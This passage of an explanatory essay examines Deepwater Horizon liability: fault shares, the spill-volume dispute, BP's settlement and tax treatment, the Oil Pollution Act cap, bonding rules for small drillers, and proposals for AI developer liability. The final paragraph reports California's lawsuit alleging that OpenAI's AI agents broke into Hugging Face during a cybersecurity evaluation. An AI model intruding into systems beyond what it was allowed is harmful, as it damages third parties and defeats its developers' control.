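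On this view, BP created the danger and Transocean mostly failed to stop it. The argument is weakest for the blowout preventer, because Transocean had years to replace its batteries.

Halliburton's 3% share of the fault was for its mudlogger's error and not for its cement. Like Transocean's crew, the mudlogger missed the rise in pressure while the pumps were off.

### Why BP paid more than 67%

BP's promises to indemnify the contractors remained in force under Barbier's findings. If a court awarded a hotel owner $100 for business lost because of oil from the well, BP's share by fault would be $67, Transocean's $30 and Halliburton's $3. BP would have to pay the contractors' $33 as well. BP also could not recover its own losses from the contractors, because Barbier had found them only negligent.

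The indemnities also reduced the effect of two rulings against Transocean. Barbier refused to limit its liability to the value of the sunken rig, partly because the company knew that its crews lacked training in diverting a blowout overboard. He also held Transocean liable to governments for their clean-up costs, since its crew could have closed the well without asking BP. But he noted that the indemnity passed those costs to BP.

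In 2013, Transocean agreed to a $1 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act and was sentenced to pay $400 million in a criminal case, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. These penalties therefore mattered much more to Transocean than its 30% share of the fault.

BP asked Barbier to amend his findings or hold a new trial. He refused on 13 November 2014, and BP appealed. BP warned investors in its *Annual Financial Report* for 2014 that how much it owed still depended partly on the appeal. It settled with the government before the Fifth Circuit ruled on the gross negligence finding, so no higher court decided whether Barbier's definition was right.

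### How many barrels

The maximum penalty also depended on how much oil had reached the sea, which nobody had measured. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana addressed this question in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015). The government argued that 5 million barrels had left the reservoir, and BP said 3.26 million. Both agreed to subtract the 810,000 barrels that ships had collected before the oil reached the sea.

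One of BP's experts, Martin Blunt, estimated the volume from the fall in pressure underground:

oil released = oil connected to the well × compressibility × drop in pressure

Compressibility is how much the rock and its fluids change in volume as pressure changes. The more compressible they are, the more oil must have escaped to produce a given drop in pressure. Blunt's figure for the rock came from laboratory tests. The government objected that BP had tested only three of the 44 samples from the well, that nearly half were too fragile to test, and that the sturdier ones would make the rock look less compressible than it was. During the spill, BP itself had used a value almost twice as high.

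Barbier thought each side had exposed weaknesses in the other's estimate, and said nobody could know the true figure precisely. He settled on 4 million barrels, close to the midpoint between the two estimates, without explaining how he chose it. After the subtraction, 3.19 million barrels counted towards the penalty.

| Barrels that reached the sea | Maximum at $1,100 a barrel | Maximum at $4,300 a barrel |
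|---|---|---|
| BP's estimate: 2.45 million | $2.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Barbier's finding: 3.19 million | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Government's estimate: 4.19 million | $4.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

If the lower of the two disputed rates for gross negligence had applied, $4,000 a barrel, the ceiling would have been $12.8 billion.

In the same ruling, Barbier rejected the claim that BP had been grossly negligent in preparing for a blowout. A major reason was that its plan had complied with federal rules and normal industry practice. He did not decide whether the plan was merely negligent.

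These were maximum penalties. Barbier had to set the actual penalty by weighing factors such as BP's culpability, its efforts to limit the damage, its other penalties for the same spill and the penalty's effect on the company. BP and the government agreed on $5.5 billion before he announced a figure. That is about $1,720 a barrel, or 40% of the $13.7 billion maximum, and $2 billion more than BP could have owed on Barbier's barrel count without the finding of gross negligence.

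### The settlement

BP announced an outline agreement with the federal government and the five Gulf states in July 2015, worth $18.7 billion. In October the Justice Department published the full terms and valued them at $20.8 billion, its largest settlement ever with a single company:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion |
| Restoring wildlife and habitats (natural resource damages) | $8.1 billion |
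| Environmental harm not yet known, and adjustments to the restoration work | up to $0.7 billion |
| Other claims, including the cost of assessing the damage | $0.6 billion |
| Economic losses of the five states | $4.9 billion |
| Economic losses of local governments | up to $1.0 billion |
| Total | $20.8 billion |

The two totals cover nearly the same deal. Unlike the July total, the October total includes $1 billion that BP had already promised for early restoration, the $0.6 billion for other claims, and almost $0.5 billion of interest in the sum for unknown harm. By law, 80% of the Clean Water Act penalty goes to restoring the Gulf region.

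The settlement gave BP about 15 years to pay the federal penalty and most of the restoration money, and about 18 years to pay the states, with the last payments due in the early 2030s. Even with interest on some of the sums, this was easier for BP to afford than paying everything at once.

Tax relief reduced the cost further. American companies cannot deduct a penalty from their taxable income, but they could generally deduct compensation and restoration costs. BP may therefore have been able to deduct up to $15.3 billion of the settlement. At the 35% corporate tax rate of the time, that could have saved it as much as $5.4 billion, almost as much as the penalty.

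### What the disaster cost BP

The 2015 settlement was well under half of BP's total bill. In November 2012 BP had agreed to plead guilty to federal crimes, including eleven felony counts over the deaths and one count of obstructing Congress over how fast oil was escaping. In January 2013 a court sentenced it to pay $4 billion, and $2.4 billion of that went to restoring natural resources.

BP also paid for the clean-up and compensated businesses and individuals for their losses. Its main settlement with private claimants, reached in 2012, had no overall limit. BP first estimated the cost at $7.8 billion, but the eventual figure was far higher.

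BP recognized most of the expense in 2010, before any court had ruled on its negligence, taking charges of $40.9 billion that year, according to its *Annual Financial Report*. By January 2018 it put the total at about $65 billion before tax, and it has added smaller charges since. The criminal sentence and the 2015 settlement come to $24.8 billion, or about 38% of that total. Most of the rest went to the clean-up and private claims.

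BP has been paying the settlement ever since. Its finance chief, Kate Thomson, told investors that it paid $1.2 billion in 2025 (MarketBeat, *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*). In October 2026 Louisiana agreed to take a single early payment of $350 million instead of the remaining instalments (Reuters, *BP, Louisiana agree to Deepwater Horizon settlement payout, resolve coastal cases*, 2026).

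On 3 December 2026 BP (2026) announced a $6.1 billion trust for its remaining obligations. BP funded it from available cash and cannot take the money back, according to MarineLink's *BP Sets Aside $6.1B for Remaining Deepwater Horizon Payments* (2026). The trust covers what BP still owes under the federal settlement and to the Gulf states, so the $6.1 billion is not an additional cost of the disaster.

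## The $75 million liability cap and whether liability prevents disasters

The disaster cost BP about $65 billion. Yet when BP drilled the Macondo well, the Oil Pollution Act capped its liability at $75 million in damages, plus clean-up costs. In the summer of 2010, Congress argued over whether such a low cap encouraged companies to take risks, and what should replace it.

### The case for and against the cap

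Greenstone (2010), in *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act*, gave a House committee the economic case for removing the cap. An oil company compares what it expects to earn from a well with what it expects to pay, including the cost of possible spills. Shielding the company from most of the cost of a spill creates what economists call moral hazard, because the company then has more reason to drill off fragile coasts and less reason to invest in safety equipment or use slow, careful methods.

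Suppose a spill would do $10 billion of damage, and a $1 million precaution would lower the chance of it by one in 1,000. On average the precaution prevents $10 million of damage, so it is well worth its cost. But if the company would pay only $75 million of the damage, the precaution saves it only $75,000 on average. A company that considered only what it would have to pay for a spill would skip the precaution.

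Greenstone doubted that safety rules could fill the gap, because a driller nearly always knows more about its well than the government does. He also expected the industry's new caution to fade with the memory of the spill. But he conceded that nobody could know whether BP would have acted differently without the cap. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate Plan to Prevent Oil Spill Should Eliminate Government Cap on Liability* (2010) also called for abolishing the cap, as an alternative to drilling bans.

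Hardly anyone defended the $75 million cap. Senators from both parties agreed at a hearing in May that it was too low (Snow, 2010, *Senate panel raises questions in call for higher liability cap*). The government was supposed to adjust it for inflation at least every three years but had not done so since 1990. The dispute was over how far to raise it. Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, called a proposed $10 billion cap arbitrary and warned that it could eliminate thousands of jobs. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, said that unlimited liability would make insurance unavailable and force more than 100 American companies out of the Gulf, leaving it to a few multinationals and state oil firms.

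Greenstone replied that the extra cost would fall on careless companies, whatever their size. That answers only part of the objection, because a careful small company can still be unable to pay for a $10 billion spill, and insurers may not be able to tell how careful it is.

### The rival bills

| Sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Robert Menendez (Democrat), original bill | Raise the cap to $10 billion, backdated to 15 April 2010 |
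| Menendez, revised bill | No cap for any company |
| David Vitter (Republican) and Murkowski | No cap for BP in this spill only, based on its promise to pay |
| Vitter and Jeff Sessions (Republican) | Cap at a company's last four quarters of profit or $150 million, whichever is greater |
| James Inhofe (Republican), using Murkowski's wording | Let the president set caps by water depth, well pressure, nearby emergency equipment and safety record |

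By mid-June, Republicans had blocked a vote on Menendez's bill three times and Menendez had blocked Vitter's bill, which applied only to BP, according to Mother Jones' *Battle of the BP Liability Bills*. By then the White House favoured abolishing the cap, although in May two of its officials had disputed Menendez's claim that it wanted unlimited liability. Snow reports in *Senate panel removes spill liability cap, passes Menendez bill* that a Senate committee approved the uncapped version of Menendez's bill by voice vote. Congress never enacted it or any of its rivals.

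Congress's deadlock is more likely explained by BP's agreement in June to President Obama's request for a $20 billion compensation fund than by objections to backdating. With the fund in place, Congress no longer had to change the law to get this spill's victims paid. Meltz (2010), in *Statement of Robert Meltz*, advised senators that constitutional challenges to backdating had at best a modest chance of success, though BP might have claimed that backdating breached its lease.

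### What became of the cap

BP formally waived the cap in October 2010, after Judge Barbier asked whether it applied (BP, 2010). BP said it had already paid many times the limit in claims. It denied that it had been grossly negligent, a finding that would have removed the cap anyway. It also urged the other responsible parties to waive their protection, but its partner Anadarko did not.

BP may have given up little by waiving the cap. The cap also does not apply if a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, and the Act does not rule out claims under state law. For these reasons, Noah Hall, a law professor quoted in *Oil Spill Liability a Complicated Legal Web* (Bowman, 2010), did not expect the cap to be a major barrier to claims against BP.

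The court at first made the cap harder to remove. A federal regulation required a well's casing and cement to prevent fluids from escaping through the well into the sea. In 2012 the government argued that the cap could not apply because the Macondo cement had plainly failed to do this. Barbier disagreed. He thought the regulation amounted to a ban on oil spills, and that if every spill violated it, the cap would rarely apply.

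In his 2014 ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, Barbier reversed himself, writing that he now understood far better how important cementing was. He held that a breach of the regulation could lift the cap and that the failure of the Macondo cementing program had been a cause of the disaster. He acknowledged that the point might be moot for BP. But if other courts follow him, the cap will protect few companies whose wells blow out because of bad cement, even if the companies were not grossly negligent.

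The cap has risen only with inflation. The government first adjusted it in January 2015, to $133.65 million (Federal Register, 2014). In 2023 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised it from $137.66 million to $167.8 million, the most it could do without a new law (BOEM, 2023). The Coast Guard still gave that figure in a May 2026 report. BP's 2015 settlement included about 29 times that amount, $4.9 billion, for the economic losses of the five Gulf states.

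The 2015 increase in the liability cap did not change how much money drillers must show they have available for a spill. In 2010 the standard requirement was only $35 million. If BP had refused to pay beyond its legal limit, according to Ramseur, the federal trust fund could have added at most $1 billion, and much of the damage would have gone uncompensated unless the victims won in court.

### When a company cannot pay

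Abolishing the cap does little to deter a company that would go bankrupt before paying. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. In the earlier example, a driller worth $500 million would save at most $500,000 on average by buying the $1 million precaution, so it would skip the precaution even without the cap. It would also have little reason to buy full insurance, because it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

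Greenstone wanted any increase in the cap to come with a requirement that companies show proof of insurance or post a bond. Otherwise companies could split themselves into small units and let one go bankrupt after a spill.

Texas tried something similar on land with a 2001 law that required every oil and gas producer to have a bond, so that money would be available for environmental damage even if the producer went bankrupt. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how much bankruptcy had protected companies from paying for harm they caused. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months and companies could not change them, so Boomhower could compare similar companies with and without bonds in the same month.

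The rule mainly affected small companies. In its first year, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Companies in the smaller four-fifths cut their output by about 5%. According to Boomhower, departing companies left about 16 unplugged "orphan" wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards.

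Violations of water-protection rules also fell by about 23%, and blowouts per active drilling rig by 69%. The blowout figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies and had to compare statewide totals before and after the law. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%, with a wide margin of error.

This is good evidence that small companies behave differently once someone has to guarantee their debts. Some of the improvement came from better practices, but the companies with the worst environmental records also left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Opponents of unlimited liability were therefore right that small producers would suffer, though in Texas many of those that left were the ones doing the damage. Texas producers complained about the rules, and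 by 2003 state legislators were considering a bill to loosen them. The bill's supporters told the Texas House Research Organization that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price.

Companies can also pass their obligations to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells often go to lower-revenue companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so a company can save a lot of money by selling an old well to a buyer that may go bankrupt before plugging it.

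None of this explains why BP failed to prevent the disaster. Violations by large Texas drillers barely changed under the bond rule, presumably because they already expected to pay for their damage. BP was far richer than any of them and did pay for the damage it caused.

The harm from some disasters could exceed even a very large company's resources. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, proposed a two-tier system for these cases. In the first tier, a single company, the well's operator, would be liable without proof of fault for everything it could pay, including through insurance, and would have to show substantial financial resources before drilling. In the second, it would pay an annual tax equal to the expected harm beyond that amount.

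Suppose an operator can pay $10 billion and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $40 billion spill. Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax would be the uncovered $30 billion multiplied by that chance, or $3 million a year. In principle, the tax makes the company bear the full risk it creates. But someone has to estimate the chance of a spill, and there are few past catastrophes to base the estimate on. The tax also has to fall when the operator becomes safer, or it gives the operator no reason to take more care. So the government would need much of the knowledge about individual wells that Greenstone said it lacked.

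### When nobody is weighing the risk

A more basic objection to relying on liability is that the people who make the dangerous decisions may not be thinking about catastrophe at all. With or without a cap, no sensible company would risk billions to save the roughly $125,000 it would have cost to repeat the negative pressure test. But the well site leaders, Vidrine and Kaluza, seem to have believed in the "bladder effect", and greater liability for BP would not have made that theory less convincing to them.

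This is probably the best explanation of the misread test, but it fits BP's profit-driven decisions, such as skipping the cement bond log, less well. Liability can also affect the crew on a rig indirectly. A company that fears a huge bill can require its staff to call an engineer on shore about any odd test result and stop rewarding them for finishing quickly. BP had strong reasons to do this before 2010, since clean-up costs had no limit and the liability cap was easy to lose, but it did not do enough.

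A safety rule can act more directly than liability. In October 2010, the government began to require negative pressure tests. But the crew at Macondo had run one without being required to, so a test requirement alone would not have saved them. The rule would also have had to define a passing result and specify who must be told about a strange one.

Prosecutors tried to hold the two well site leaders, Vidrine and Kaluza, personally responsible. In 2012 a grand jury charged each of them with 22 counts of manslaughter, two for each man killed, and one misdemeanour under the Clean Water Act. The courts threw out half of the manslaughter counts because the old statute behind them, on deaths aboard ships, did not cover men in charge of drilling. Prosecutors dropped the other half in December 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. Kaluza went to trial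 on the same charge in February 2016, and the jury acquitted him.

These outcomes probably did little to frighten other well site leaders, though three years under a manslaughter charge is a heavy punishment in itself. Harsher sentences might have made people on rigs more careful, but they might also have made them less willing to talk to investigators.

American waters have not had a spill as large as Deepwater Horizon since 2010, though there have been smaller accidents, including a gas well off Louisiana that blew out and caught fire in 2013. In 2023, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that safety in the Gulf had improved, but unevenly. It is hard to attribute the improvement to liability, because the government wrote new drilling rules and set up a separate safety agency in the same period, while the cap rose only with inflation. Still, other oil companies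 saw BP pay for the spill, which may have made them more careful.

The absence of a second disaster is weak evidence. If spills this large happened once every 30 years on average, the chance of going 16 years without one would still be better than even. Macondo is limited evidence too, because it shows that a rich company facing an enormous bill can still be reckless, but not how many blowouts the fear of such a bill has prevented.

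### Liability for AI developers

The problem of companies that cannot pay could also arise with artificial intelligence. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that an AI catastrophe could cause damage far exceeding its developer's assets, or leave nobody able to sue. The threat of paying compensation afterwards would then deter very little. Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for this risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

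Suppose a developer releases a system with a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which the developer could never pay for. The expected harm is $100 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a one in ten chance of causing a minor accident first. If a court would then add $1 billion in punitive damages, the developer faces an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected harm it imposes on everyone else.

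Courts could not easily do this under current American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. Even recklessness did not make BP liable for them. The size of the award would also be a problem. Bowman reported that the Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill to about $500 million, roughly equal to the compensation. The Court was applying maritime law, but the Constitution also limits awards that are many times larger than the harm. In Weil's example of a minor accident, the punitive damages might be a hundred times the compensation.

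Other critics doubt that courts should set standards at all. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that lawsuits are too slow and unpredictable to do this for AI. Ball would let developers opt in to oversight by licensed private bodies in return for protection from many lawsuits. The quality of those bodies would be crucial, since developers could seek out a lenient one.

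Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move AI liability law in opposite directions, though neither focuses on catastrophes. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. It would not protect developers who act recklessly. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings.

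AI development most resembles oil drilling in what companies know and the pressure they face. AI developers know more about their systems than regulators do, as drillers do about their wells, and they lose money and fall behind competitors when they stop to check something. Most of the harm from a serious accident would also fall on people outside the company.

The comparison with AI is weaker on the things that made BP pay. The Oil Pollution Act designates the leaseholder as responsible in advance, whereas harm from AI may involve a developer, another company that modified the system, and a user. Texas insurers could set premiums from a driller's record, but there is no record of AI catastrophes for insurers to use. BP also survived its disaster with enough money to pay for it, and Weil fears that an AI developer might not.

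Courts may soon have to consider a smaller accident. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but under Weil's proposal, a court would also consider how much worse it could have been and charge OpenAI for that risk.
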